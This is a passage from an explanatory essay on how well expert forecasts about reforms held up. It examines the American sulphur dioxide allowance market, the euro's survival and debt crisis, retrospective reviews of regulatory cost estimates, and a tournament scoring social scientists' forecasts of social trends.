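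Engineers achieved the large cuts that the industry's statements might have led readers to think impossible. Cole did not call them impossible in his letter, but he proposed letting an official decide whether the technology existed before requiring it. Under that rule, the three-way converter could not have been required until somebody had developed it. Dexter concludes that regulation encouraged the invention.

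Starkman also predicted in 1972 that the last part of the cleanup would cost more than it was worth. He cited a government committee's estimate that the standards would cost $95.1 billion over ten years and bring benefits of between $18.3 billion and $46.3 billion. Most of the cost came from the nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams per mile. That limit did not take effect on time, because Congress relaxed it to 1.0 grams per mile in 1977, so the estimate is little help in judging the cost of the rules that did.

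### A market in sulphur dioxide

The American clean air rules of the 1970s helped to cause the acid rain problem that Congress tackled in 1990. Power companies had to reduce pollution near their plants, so they built more than 400 tall chimneys that carried it away. According to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012), sulphur dioxide rose high into the atmosphere and came down as acid rain tens or hundreds of miles away, where people feared that it was damaging lakes and forests.

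The 1990 law limited the total amount of sulphur dioxide that power stations could release. The government gave each company permits, called allowances, that each covered one ton. A company that reduced its emissions cheaply could sell its spare permits or save them for later, and one that found reductions expensive could buy permits instead. The first phase began in 1995 and covered the 263 dirtiest generating units. The second began in 2000, covered nearly all power stations that burned fossil fuels, and set a long-term limit of 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Companies had to pay a fine of $2,000 for each ton not covered by a permit, and almost all companies complied with the law.

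In 1997 Carol Browner, the head of the EPA, cited this law to defend new limits on other pollutants. She testified that in 1990 industry had projected a permit price of about $1,500, and that permits were now selling for less than $100. Katie McGinty, a White House adviser, said that the country had cut acid rain for less than a tenth of the predicted price. The trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly quotes both of them at the start of an article that set out to correct such claims.

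In *The cost of reducing utility SO2 emissions*, Smith, Platt and Ellerman (1998) found that the original studies had forecast costs of $225 to $500 a ton once the second phase was fully in force, and less before then. The average cost in the first phase was about $200, and the latest estimates for the second phase were $185 to $220. The law was therefore costing about as much as the lower forecasts. Smith, Platt and Ellerman objected that officials were using the supposed tenfold error to dismiss cost estimates for new rules.

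### Three ways to state a cost

Much of the confusion came from comparing average costs, marginal costs and permit prices with one another. In an invented example, a law requires power companies to remove three tons of sulphur dioxide. Plant A can remove a ton for $50, plant B for $150 and plant C for $400. The total is $600, so the average cost is $200 a ton. The marginal cost, meaning the cost of removing the last ton, is $400. In a well-informed market the permit price should also be about $400, because C would buy a permit instead of cleaning up if the permit cost less than that.

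Now suppose that C's $400 consists of $330 for building a scrubber, a device that removes sulphur from chimney gas, and $70 for running it. C builds the scrubber, and then demand for permits turns out to be weaker than expected. C has already spent the $330, so it will keep running the scrubber as long as that costs less than buying a permit. The permit price could fall to about $70 while the companies' average cost is still $200. Anyone who compared the forecast of $400 with the price of $70 would think costs had fallen by more than 80 per cent, although the companies had spent exactly the amount forecast.

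The real market was similar. *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices* (Montero and Ellerman, 1998) reports that reductions in 1995 cost an average of $187 a ton, and the most expensive scrubber cost $773 a ton. Permits sold for an average of $105 in 1995 and 1996. An official could have quoted any of these numbers as the cost of a ton, but only the $187 figure is what companies spent, on average, for each ton they removed.

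However, in 1993 the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, had predicted a price of $273 for 1995, more than two and a half times the actual price. Total costs were also below at least one official estimate. According to Chan, Stavins and colleagues (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments*, the EPA had expected in 1990 that the programme would cost $6.1 billion. Two 1998 estimates were $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion. If the law removed ten million tons a year, as it aimed to, $6.1 billion would be about $610 a ton, above the range that Smith and colleagues found. Depending on the forecast, the law cost either about as much as expected or less than a third as much, and none of these comparisons supports the claim of a tenth.

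### Cheap coal by rail

Most of the error in the price forecast came from a fall in the cost of transporting low-sulphur coal. The Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana has coal that is low in sulphur and cheap to mine, but it is far from most American power stations. Until the late 1970s a federal commission set railway freight rates. Congress then let the railways set their own, and the average cost of carrying this coal to power stations in the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Many plants switched to it because it was cheaper, which reduced their sulphur emissions.

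Montero and Ellerman attribute 60 per cent of the gap between the predicted and actual permit prices, or about $100 of the $167, to the unexpected spread of western coal. They attribute another 27 per cent to decisions that companies could not reverse. Some companies had built scrubbers or signed long contracts for low-sulphur coal because they expected expensive permits, and they kept cutting emissions after the price fell. The rest came from power stations that chose to join the programme early and from heavier use of the plants with scrubbers.

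Forecasters in 1990 could have foreseen part of this. Emissions from the units in the first phase had already fallen from 9.3 million tons in 1985 to 8.7 million in 1990, and they reached 7.6 million in 1993, although the plants were burning about as much fuel as before. *Why Are Allowance Prices So Low?* (Ellerman and Montero, 1996) concluded that most of the decline up to 1993 had little to do with the acid rain law. Schmalensee and Stavins attributed about a third of the reductions in the programme's first years to the railways.

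### The price spike

A low permit price was weak evidence that cutting sulphur was cheap, because the price could change quickly. Permits sold for $273 at the EPA's 2004 auction and $703 at the 2005 auction, and the price passed $1,200 later in 2005 before falling just as fast. Someone who checked Browner's claim at the peak would have thought the $1,500 forecast was nearly right.

The main cause of the spike was a rule the government announced in May 2005 to reduce emissions to 70 per cent below their 2003 level. Power stations in the affected states would have to give up three permits instead of one for each ton they emitted. Companies could save existing permits for use under the new rule, so the permits immediately became more valuable. Disruptions to fuel supplies pushed the price higher. Damaged railway tracks interrupted deliveries of low-sulphur coal from the Powder River Basin, so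 some plants went back to high-sulphur coal and needed more permits. Hurricanes Katrina and Rita also interrupted supplies of natural gas.

The price fell when the government said it would reconsider the rule and companies expected a legal challenge. North Carolina and other opponents sued in June 2006. The price dropped from $315 to $115 on the day in July 2008 when a court struck the rule down. Later rules restricted trading between states so tightly that permits sold for 56 cents in 2012. The price was that low mainly because hardly anyone needed a permit by then, since plants still had to meet other, stricter rules. Neither the peak price nor the later collapse measured the cost of the 1990 law.

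### What trading saved

Cheap western coal would have lowered the cost of any law that let power companies choose their fuel, so the programme's low cost does not by itself show that trading worked as its supporters had predicted. Showing this requires comparing the programme with a law that achieved the same total reduction without trading.

Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, estimated that trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform standard, which sets one maximum emission rate for every plant. They used the choices that 761 generating units had actually made about coal and scrubbers to predict what the same units would have done under that standard. Two earlier studies had predicted annual savings of $784 million and $1.92 billion for the second phase. All three figures are in 1995 dollars.

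The shortfall is probably smaller than those figures suggest. In 2002 companies were still using permits they had saved or bought, so the units in the study emitted 40 per cent more than their own permits for the year allowed. Companies gain less from trading when the limit is easier to meet. The study also left out the savings from postponing expensive reductions. Chan and colleagues therefore call their $200 million a lower bound. Stricter rules soon replaced the programme, so nobody could observe the settled market that the earlier studies had described. Trading did save money, as predicted, but there is no good evidence that the savings ever became as large as the forecasts.

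Trading also shifted pollution to places where it affected more people, which total tonnage does not measure. Many sellers of permits were in thinly populated areas west of the Mississippi, while many buyers were in the Midwest and East, where more people lived downwind. Chan and colleagues estimated that in 2002 this shift did $2.1 billion more damage to health than if every unit had kept to its original permits, an increase of about 1.8 per cent. That figure covers every unit in the programme, so it should not be subtracted from the $200 million. For the 761 units, they found slightly less damage to health with trading than under the uniform standard.

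### Benefits that the forecasters missed

The largest error in predicting the 1990 law's effects was to underestimate its benefits. The White House had looked mainly at costs, and the only benefits it considered were to lakes and forests. Some studies at the time expected benefits about equal to the costs. Schmalensee and Stavins collected later estimates, which put the benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year and the costs at $0.5 billion to $2 billion.

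More than 95 per cent of those benefits came from better human health. Sulphur dioxide turns into fine particles in the air, which people breathe in. Evidence that such particles cause illness and death grew quickly in the ten years after Congress passed the law. The lakes and forests recovered much more slowly than people had hoped. Schmalensee and Stavins conclude that the government was right to act but did so for the wrong reason.

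The dollar figures depend heavily on the value given to a human life. Chan and colleagues used $6 million for each death avoided, and at that value $59 billion would correspond to nearly 10,000 deaths avoided a year. Even with half that value and the highest cost estimate, the benefits would be almost fifteen times as large as the costs.

Health had a surprisingly small place in the debate. In 1954 the Beaver Committee had blamed smoke from home fires for deaths "year in and year out", and not only during smogs. But the air over American cities in 1990 was far cleaner than London's had been, and researchers did not yet have strong evidence that fine particles were killing people at those levels. Policymakers might have chosen a stricter limit if they had known about the health benefits and the low costs. The law gave the EPA no power to tighten the limit as the evidence came in, so the government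 tried to do it through the separate rule that sent permit prices soaring in 2005.

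## The euro

On 1 January 1999, eleven European countries permanently fixed their exchange rates and gave control of their interest rates to a new European Central Bank (ECB). Euro notes and coins replaced the old currencies three years later. Some economists had predicted that the euro would never start or would soon break up, and so far they have been wrong. Others had warned of serious trouble when a recession hit some members harder than others, and the debt crisis of 2010 to 2012 largely proved them right. There is little evidence of the very large gains in trade and income that supporters forecast. Economists who judged the forecasts in 2009 reached the opposite verdict from those who judged them in 2010, because the crisis began in between.

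### What a country gives up

A country with its own currency has two ways to soften a recession. Its central bank can cut interest rates, which encourages people to borrow and spend. Its currency can also fall, which makes its goods cheaper abroad. A member of a currency union can do neither by itself.

In an invented example, North uses the crown and South uses the peso, and one peso buys one crown. A southern chair costs 100 pesos, so a northerner pays 100 crowns for it. Then buyers everywhere come to prefer northern furniture. Unemployment rises from 6 to 12 per cent in South but falls to 3 per cent in North, where prices start to climb. South's central bank cuts its interest rate to 1 per cent, and North's central bank raises its rate to 5 per cent. The peso falls by 15 per cent against the crown, so northerners can buy the chair for 85 crowns, although no southern worker has taken a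 pay cut in pesos. Southern factories start hiring again.

If the two countries share a currency, their central bank might set a rate of 3 per cent, which is too high for South and too low for North. The chair becomes cheaper only if southern firms cut their costs, which mostly means cutting wages. Workers resist wage cuts, so the adjustment can take years of high unemployment. Lower wages also make debts harder to repay, because a family whose pay falls by 15 per cent still owes the same amount on its house.

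The theory of optimum currency areas, which the economist Robert Mundell began in 1961, sets out when countries can safely share a currency. Sharing one is less risky if the same shocks hit all the members at once, if wages adjust easily, or if workers readily move from struggling members to stronger ones. A common budget also helps, because it can collect less tax from a struggling member and pay it more in benefits.

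Milton Friedman (1997) described how the United States adjusted when the oil embargo of the 1970s brought a boom to Texas and unemployment to the industrial Midwest. Migration, federal money and changes in wages and prices soon reduced the difference. *The euro* (Jonung and Drea 2008), a survey of what American economists wrote about the European plan, gives two estimates of how much the federal budget helped. When a region's income fell by a dollar, lower taxes and higher federal payments offset 40 cents by one estimate and 28 cents by the other. The European Union (EU) had nothing comparable, its wages were less flexible, and its workers seldom moved between countries.

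The theory did not lead everyone to oppose the euro. Mundell himself defended the euro against Friedman in a 2001 debate, which the blog post *Friedman vs Mundell revisited* (2011) describes. Jeffrey Frankel and Andrew Rose argued that countries might pass the test after joining, because a shared currency would increase trade between them and make their economies rise and fall together.

### Cheaper borrowing and more trade

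The European Commission, the EU's executive, made the official economic case for the single currency in *One market, one money* (1990). The economist Patrick Minford called the study a "heroic attempt" at measurement. By his account, the Commission speculated that ending currency uncertainty and exchange costs might be worth as much as 10 per cent of the EU's output. Very little of this estimated gain came from saving the cost of changing money. According to *Concrete steps towards monetary union* (1990), that cost could reach 2 or 3 per cent for cash but varied with the size of the transaction.

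Nearly all of the 10 per cent came from a lower risk premium, the extra return investors demand for taking a risk. Suppose lenders charge a German firm 5 per cent and an Italian firm 9 per cent, because the lira may fall before the Italian firm repays. A shared currency removes that risk. If the Italian firm can then borrow at 5 per cent, it can build factories that would have lost money at 9 per cent.

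Interest rates did converge, and by the mid-2000s the Greek and Spanish governments could borrow almost as cheaply as the German government. But much of the cheap money paid for houses and government deficits. Daniel Gros (2017), in *One Market, One Money*, wrote that the Commission's economists had not recognized that a single currency would encourage huge cross-border financial flows, which later led to a costly crisis.

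Rose made the boldest claim about trade. He estimated that countries sharing a currency traded about three times as much as similar countries with separate currencies. To get this estimate, he compared countries' actual trade with the predictions of a gravity model, which are based on the size of two countries' economies and the distance between them. The euro was too new to provide any data, so his evidence came from older and mostly much smaller currency unions.

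In 2002 Andrew Rose and Reuven Glick found that when countries left currency unions, their trade with their former partners dropped sharply. They assumed that joining would have the opposite effect and, as they later recalled, predicted "a near doubling in bilateral trade" for countries that adopted a common currency. But countries often leave a currency union when they become independent or quarrel with their partners, and either event could reduce trade anyway.

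Several economists who studied the euro's first years estimated that it had raised trade between members by 15 per cent or less. Rose's first estimate implied that trade would triple.

Glick and Rose later re-estimated the effect on trade with 15 years of data on the euro. *Currency Unions and Trade: A Post-EMU Mea Culpa* (2015) (EMU is the economic and monetary union) found "a mildly stimulating effect at best". In the revised version, *Currency Unions and Trade: A Post-EMU Reassessment* (2016), their preferred method put the increase in exports at around 50 per cent. They warned in both versions that the answer depended so much on the statistical method that they had little confidence in any estimate. Martin Feldstein, in *The Political Economy of the European Economic and Monetary Union* (1997), had expected "at most, small trade and investment gains". His forecast looks closer than a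 tripling of trade, but the estimates vary too much to confirm it.

### Whether the euro would start

In the early 1990s it was reasonable to doubt that the euro would start on time. Danish voters rejected the treaty in June 1992, and over the next year currency speculators broke the system that had kept European exchange rates within narrow bands. Countries also had to meet limits on inflation, interest rates, deficits and debt to join, and in 1994 only Germany and Luxembourg met them all.

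Jonung and Drea's survey includes several forecasts from this period. In 1992 Feldstein thought it highly improbable that Europe would begin the twenty-first century with a successful monetary union. In 1994 Barry Eichengreen and Jeffry Frieden thought the most likely outcome was a small union of France, Germany and some of their northern neighbours. Patricia Pollard, an economist at the Federal Reserve, was more accurate about the date, writing in 1995 that the euro could not start in 1997 and would probably be at least two years late. It started in 1999, and the first members included Italy, Spain and Portugal.

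Friedman admitted in a letter of March 1999 that he had misjudged the governments and had never expected them to show the discipline they needed to qualify for the euro (Martino 2008, *Milton Friedman and the Euro*). Martino thought they had shown less discipline than Friedman believed, since many had used creative accounting to meet the limit on deficits. Either way, the sceptics had underestimated how much governments wanted to join.

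### Whether it would last

Friedman made several forecasts about the euro. In a 1998 interview, quoted in Reason's *Milton Friedman Saw the Euro Crisis Coming*, he said that it "may work out all right" but would probably be "a source of great trouble". In April 1999 he told Martino that governments would almost certainly not abandon it before 2002, because its defects would take time to appear. Both were good forecasts, but in July 2002 he told a German magazine that the euro would break up within five to fifteen years, according to Central Banking's *Friedman predicts euro's end within 15 years*. By July 2017 it had not broken up, and its membership had grown from 12 countries to 19.

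In a more famous forecast, reported by Desmond Lachman in RealClearWorld's *Was Milton Friedman Right About the Euro?* (2010), Friedman said in January 1999 that the euro would not survive Europe's first major recession. In Eichengreen's milder version, in Project Syndicate's *The Non-Crisis of the Euro*, Friedman warned in 1998 that the first serious downturn would test Europe's commitment to the currency. The downturn did test that commitment, but the euro survived. The stronger version is also hard to reconcile with Friedman's letters to Martino, in which he was "less pessimistic" than before.

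### How it would come under strain

Forecasts of how the euro would get into trouble were much more accurate than forecasts of its collapse. In *EMU and International Conflict* (1997), Feldstein predicted that a country whose exports fell would be unable to devalue its currency or cut its interest rate, and that the euro's rules would stop it from running a deficit above 3 per cent of output to revive demand. The country would then quarrel with the other members, which did not share its problem. In an article from the same year, reprinted in 2015, Friedman argued that changes in exchange rates could have dealt with uneven shocks, but that the euro would turn them into "divisive political issues".

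Feldstein was less accurate on other points. He saw a strong risk that the ECB would allow higher inflation, but inflation stayed close to 2 per cent for most of the first decade and was often below that in the second. He thought the euro would lead to a political union with its own foreign and military policy, which has not happened. He also called war within Europe "abhorrent but not impossible". In *Reflections on Americans' Views of the Euro Ex Ante* (2009), he pointed out that he had never said the euro would lead to war, and blamed the misunderstanding on the magazine's cover, which advertised his article as "EMU and War". This is fair, but "not impossible" is as noncommittal as the General Motors executive's "conceivable".

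### A verdict after ten good years

Lars Jonung and Eoin Drea presented their survey in January 2009, for the euro's tenth anniversary. They reviewed about 190 publications from 1989 to 2002 and found that economists at American universities were mostly sceptical of the euro, while those at the Federal Reserve were more favourable. They concluded that the pessimistic forecasts "have not materialized". They wrote that the euro was well established, that it had caused no political turmoil, and that its members' economies had become more alike. Jonung was an adviser at the European Commission, which had promoted the euro, although the paper gave only his and Drea's own views.

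Jonung and Drea blamed the theory of optimum currency areas for the pessimism. They thought it led Americans to compare the euro with freely floating currencies, when Europe's practical alternative was a system of fixed rates that kept breaking down. The sceptics also neglected how long change takes when they compared Europe's new union with the mature American one, which by one historian's estimate had needed about 150 years to become an optimum currency area.

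These criticisms weaken the case that Europe should have kept its separate currencies, but the warning about uneven recessions was still untested, because the euro had not yet been through a severe one. Ten years of survival was also weak evidence that the euro would last. A 3 per cent annual chance of a break-up would have given it a 74 per cent chance of surviving its first ten years, only somewhat lower than the 95 per cent implied by an annual chance of 0.5 per cent.

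Feldstein said at the same conference that the ten years had not been particularly challenging. But unemployment had now reached 12.8 per cent in Spain, compared with 7.5 per cent in Germany, and he said the next few years would be "an important testing time".

### The debt crisis

In October 2009 a new Greek government revealed that the country's deficit was far larger than the previous government had reported. Investors became unwilling to lend to Greece, and in May 2010 it needed emergency loans from other euro countries and the International Monetary Fund. Ireland and Portugal soon needed loans too, and Spain needed them to rescue its banks. Greece could not devalue, so it cut wages and public spending. Its output fell by about a quarter, and by 2013 more than a quarter of its workers were unemployed. Greek and German politicians blamed each other, much as Feldstein and Friedman had predicted.

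Jonung and Drea published the final version of their survey in January 2010, with its verdict unchanged. That May, *Man Bites Dog* (2010), from the Washington think tank CEPR, used the same survey to argue that American economists had been right. It pointed out that they had worried about the lack of a central government that could even out differences between members, and that this lack was now at the centre of the crisis.

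The sceptics correctly identified what the members would lack in a crisis, but most did not foresee the source of the euro's worst crisis. In the standard theory a shock comes from outside, like the change in taste that hurt South's chair makers. This one came partly from the cheaper borrowing that the Commission had counted as the euro's main benefit. Once the risk premium had nearly vanished, banks in richer countries lent heavily to the weaker members, and then suddenly stopped. Reinhart and Trebesch (2016) show that Greece's private foreign debt surged after it adopted the euro, and its public debt to official lenders surged after the crisis.

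Nobody knows how Greece would have done with its own currency. Zettelmeyer (2018), in *Lessons from the 2000–2002 Crisis in Argentina*, compares Greece with Argentina, which defaulted in December 2001 and gave up its fixed exchange rate with the dollar a few days later. Argentina's output then fell by about 11 per cent, but began a sustained recovery in 2003. Greece's loss was more than twice as large and lasted longer, as the sceptics' theory would suggest. However, the 11 per cent excludes the two years of recession Argentina had already had, and the two countries differed in many other ways.

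### Repairs to the euro

In July 2012 ECB president Mario Draghi promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. In September the bank announced that it would buy the bonds of governments in trouble if they accepted certain conditions. Interest rates in Spain and Italy fell, and the ECB never had to buy any bonds under the plan. Euro governments opened a permanent rescue fund in October, and in 2014 the ECB began to supervise the largest banks. Eichengreen had proposed in 1992 that the treaty relax its limits on the ECB's role in bank supervision.

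Forecasters who expected the euro to collapse can therefore say that governments changed it to prevent a collapse. This excuse is better than most, because the changes are on record and dealt directly with the danger. But these forecasters were also predicting, in effect, that governments would fail to repair the euro in time, and they were wrong about that. An economist offered a weaker excuse in *The Demise of the Euro*. He had predicted in 1999 that the euro would last five years at most, and said the forecast might have proved right if governments had not altered the rules on deficits. Governments did loosen those rules, but it is far from clear that enforcing them would have ended the euro.

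Feldstein also expected the EU to collect much more tax and make large transfers to countries with rising unemployment. During the debt crisis, governments mostly made loans with strict conditions instead. In 2020 the EU did agree to borrow up to €750 billion for pandemic recovery, partly to fund grants, but only as a temporary measure. It still has no common budget on the scale of the US federal budget.

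### The date of judgement

The verdict on the sceptics depends on which forecast is being judged and when.

| Date | State of the euro | "It will not last" | "Uneven recessions will cause serious trouble" |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 16 members after ten fairly calm years | Looked wrong | Hardly tested |
| May 2010 | Greece needed emergency loans | Looked possible | Looked right |
| June 2015 | Greece was close to leaving | Looked plausible | Looked right |
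| January 2026 | 21 members, and none had left | Wrong so far | Right about 2010–12 |

People who judged the euro during a crisis often assumed that the crisis would end badly. When the ECB limited its emergency support for Greek banks in June 2015, Charles Wyplosz wrote in *Grexit* (2015) that this decision was triggering Greece's exit from the euro, but Greece stayed. In March 2020, Oliver Hartwich suggested in *Brace for European financial Armageddon* (2020) that Friedman might have been wrong only about the timing and that the euro could fail in its second recession, but the currency survived the pandemic.

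Other forecasters of collapse gave no date, which makes their predictions harder to score than Friedman's prediction of a break-up by 2017. According to Fortune (2016), the economist Joseph Stiglitz told a Reuters forum that the euro was doomed and that its end would be messy. Bernard Connolly, whom MoneyWeek's *Bernard Connolly* credits with predicting the crisis, said that the weaker members would eventually have to leave, but added, "Who knows how long it takes". His foresight about the crisis does not make his forecast of departures any more certain.

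Bulgaria became the 21st member of the euro area on 1 January 2026, according to the ECB's *Bulgaria introduces the euro* (2026). About 358 million people now use the euro, according to The Sofia Globe's *ECB President*. Czechia, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden are the six EU countries that still have their own currencies, according to bne IntelliNews' *Bulgaria becomes 21st eurozone member* (2026). In a European Commission poll in spring 2025, more than four in five people in the euro area supported the euro. Bulgarians were more doubtful. Agence Europe's *Bulgaria is 21st member of euro area* (2026) reports that fears about inflation and anger over corruption had brought down their government a few weeks before the country joined.

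## What happens when forecasts are scored in bulk

The seven reforms described so far cannot show how often experts are wrong. They are famous because they were large and bitterly disputed, and the forecasts that survive are mostly ones that somebody wanted to quote. Even a random sample of seven would be too small. If experts were wrong about half of all reforms, more than a fifth of such samples would contain five or more wrong forecasts.

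To calculate an error rate, researchers need a reference class, which is a set of comparable past cases chosen regardless of outcome. They can then work out a base rate, which is how often something happened in those cases. Researchers have assembled such sets for the cost of regulations, social trends and political events, though none is a random sample. Government agencies overestimate the total cost of a rule more often than they underestimate it, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. Social scientists mostly forecast broad trends no better than simple statistical rules or the general public, though they do better at predicting the results of experiments.

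### The cost of obeying a rule

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, three economists at the American research institute Resources for the Future, is the best-known review of compliance costs. They consulted more than 50 specialists to find rules for which a government agency had estimated the cost beforehand and someone, usually an independent researcher, had estimated it afterwards. They found 25, most of them from the EPA or the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces. They generally counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure was within 25 per cent of it.

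| What the agency forecast | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other hazard | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

According to the paper's summary, six estimates of total cost were too low, but in its detailed results, six is the number of estimates of cost per unit that were too low. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), the journal version, covers 28 rules and reports that the agencies overestimated total cost for 14 and underestimated it for three.

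Total cost was often lower than forecast because the rule also achieved less than the agency had expected. Suppose an agency expects a rule to remove 1,000 tons of pollution at $200 a ton, for a total of $200,000. If the factories are cleaner than the agency thought, or some of them ignore the rule, they might remove only 600 tons, which costs $120,000 at $200 a ton. The agency's forecast of total cost was then two-thirds too high, even though its forecast of cost per ton was right.

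Firms spent far less than OSHA had forecast on a 1976 rule to protect workers at coke ovens, mainly because many of them did not fully comply. In the EPA's programme for inspecting cars, repairs cost slightly more than the agency expected and reduced emissions by much less. A rule's low total cost therefore does not by itself prove that the warnings were exaggerated, because its benefits may have been low too. Between them, the EPA and OSHA overestimated the cost per unit six times and underestimated it six times.

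Some overestimates came from underrating people's ability to adapt. In the 1970s officials considered a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical that had contaminated cattle. They estimated that it would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 animals. Farmers destroyed only three because they found other ways to deal with the contamination.

By contrast, governments tend to underestimate the cost of their own projects. Harrington and colleagues mention a study of new railways in eight American cities, where local officials had greatly overestimated ridership and underestimated the cost of building and running the lines. An agency and its contractors both want a project to go ahead, so neither has much reason to publicize rising costs, whereas firms that have to pay for a regulation complain loudly if the official estimate is too low. This may help explain why officials underestimated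 the costs of the National Health Service and Medicare but overestimated those of many environmental rules. Forecasters choosing a reference class for a new reform should therefore consider who will pay for it.

### Later reviews of the same question

The two later reviews add new cases but do not establish how often agencies err. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern 2018) summarizes nine new case studies with 34 comparisons between forecasts and results. In the 12 cost comparisons, ten forecasts were too high and two were too low. In the 22 comparisons of benefits or effectiveness, ten forecasts were too high, six too low and six accurate.

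The count of ten overestimates to two underestimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ten came from only three studies. Five came from a study of energy standards for five kinds of household appliance, and four from a study of a loan programme for sewage works in four states. The appliance study credited the standards with any technical progress that officials had not foreseen. If that choice was mistaken, it could have distorted all five results in the same way. Morgenstern had hoped to study whole classes of regulation, which would have reduced the risk of choosing unusual ones, but the data were not available, so the project chose among researchers' proposals instead. He says that nobody can draw statistical inferences from the results.

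One of the two underestimates was for the American renewable fuel rules, and some of industry's complaints about them had been justified. Fuel companies could comply by buying credits, and in 2013 their price exceeded the EPA's cost estimate by as much as 1,400 per cent. The price is an upper limit on the cost, and speculation probably inflated it, but even the average price was well above the estimate. The other underestimate was for the second phase of the sulphur dioxide market. Harrington and colleagues had counted it as an overestimate, using a different forecast and a different measure of cost.

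In *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) focused on the causes of forecasting errors. They examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and found that firms had complied with ten of the rules in ways the agency had not expected. Two of the three economists worked at the EPA, which published the paper without adopting its views.

Water suppliers, for example, often removed arsenic with an iron-based filter material that the EPA had left out of its analysis because it was still in pilot trials. Car factories changed their paint, although the agency had expected most of them to install equipment to treat the fumes. It had also expected railways to rebuild most of their main-line locomotives to meet a new standard, but they rebuilt only 6 per cent. Some paper mills avoided part of the cost of treating their waste water by making less bleached paper.

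An agency that tries to allow for inventions can expect too much from them. The EPA underestimated the cost of the fuel rules partly because it counted on large supplies of cellulosic ethanol that producers could not yet make.

The most common source of error, affecting eight of the 13 rules, was a wrong assumption about what would have happened without the rule. Failure to allow properly for new technology affected six. Few of the studies could estimate a rule's total cost, so Fraas and colleagues offer much better evidence about why forecasts are wrong than about whether they are usually too high.

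### Why a high ratio does not prove bias

A reviewer may summarize the accuracy of many cost forecasts by dividing each forecast by the actual cost and averaging the results. The average is usually above one. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?*, a 2011 working paper by the EPA economist R. David Simpson, shows that this does not imply that agencies exaggerate costs. Simpson later published the paper in the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

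Suppose officials forecast that each of two rules will cost £100 million, but the first costs £50 million and the second £200 million. The ratios of forecast to actual cost are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. That average suggests that officials overestimate costs by a quarter, although the errors are symmetrical and the two rules together cost £250 million, £50 million more than forecast.

Averaging the ratios of forecast to actual cost is misleading because a forecast that is far too high can produce a ratio of 5 or 10, while one that is far too low can only produce a ratio between 0 and 1. If one forecast is double the actual cost and another is half, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 suggests that officials overestimate costs by a quarter. Dividing actual cost by forecast instead gives 0.5 and 2. The average is still 1.25, but it now suggests that actual costs exceed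 forecasts by a quarter. Multiplying the ratios avoids the problem, because 2 times 0.5 is 1 whichever way the division is done.

Counting overestimates and underestimates can mislead too. If nine rules cost £60 million each and a tenth costs £460 million, an official who forecasts £100 million for every rule will overestimate nine of the ten costs but get the £1 billion total exactly right. Simpson gives reasons to expect a few very expensive rules. For instance, the total cost of a rule is the cost per plant multiplied by the number of plants, and occasionally both are high.

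He then tested for bias in the forecasts for 18 rules from the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, and could not show that they were too high or too low on average. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate bias. The journal version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), warns that failing to find bias in such limited data is not a strong argument that there is none.

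The size of the individual errors is more worrying. The forecasts ranged from about a fifth of the later estimate to eleven times as much. Routinely cutting official cost estimates by a quarter to correct for a supposed bias would barely improve the worst overestimates and would make the underestimates worse.

The other reviews also leave the direction of the bias in doubt. According to Simpson, none of them found more underestimates than overestimates. But in the largest, by the White House budget office in 2005, 16 forecasts were too high, 12 were too low and 12 were about right. That review also took nine of its rules from Harrington and colleagues, so the reviews are not independent of one another.

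Industry's own cost forecasts seem to be worse. In a 1997 study, Hart Hodges found that they exceeded the later figure for all 12 regulations and were more than double it for 11. Harrington and colleagues objected that a version of this work sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast rather than with what firms spent. They also pointed out that an industry's protests can delay a rule for years while engineers find cheaper ways to comply. The original estimate may have been roughly right for the date first proposed.

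### A year of social trends

Most of the wider effects that reformers and their opponents predict are changes in how people think, feel and behave, which prices and accounts do not measure. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a test, begun in 2020, of whether social scientists could forecast such changes. Teams received more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization, and prejudice about race and gender. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021 for the measures they chose. In the second, which began in November 2020, 120 teams used newer data to forecast the six months through April 2021.

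The organizers compared the teams with 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical rules: that a measure would return to its past average, that it would keep changing as randomly as before, and that it would continue along a straight line. They scored each forecast by dividing its average error by the typical past change from one month to the next. If support for a party usually moved by one point a month and a team's forecasts were wrong by three points on average, the team scored 3.

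In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three rules on only one of 12 measures, openly stated bias about women and careers. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias, but the straight line clearly beat them on political polarization. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four measures, but the evidence was strong only for life satisfaction.

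The first months of the pandemic made this an unusually hard test. Many teams started from the latest figures, which ended in March 2020, and several measures then moved sharply before starting to return to normal. As a result, forecasts for the first six months were worse than those for the next six, even though the later months were further away. Teams that entered both tournaments improved their forecasts for the same months once they had more data. But they did no better than teams that joined in November, so having forecast before and seen the results gave them no apparent advantage.

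About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition. The teams that used past data did better, and the teams without data did not beat them on any measure. Simpler statistical models were more accurate than complicated ones. Teams were also more accurate if their members came from several disciplines, had published research on the subject or had entered forecasting competitions before. A team's confidence in its forecast was unrelated to the forecast's accuracy.

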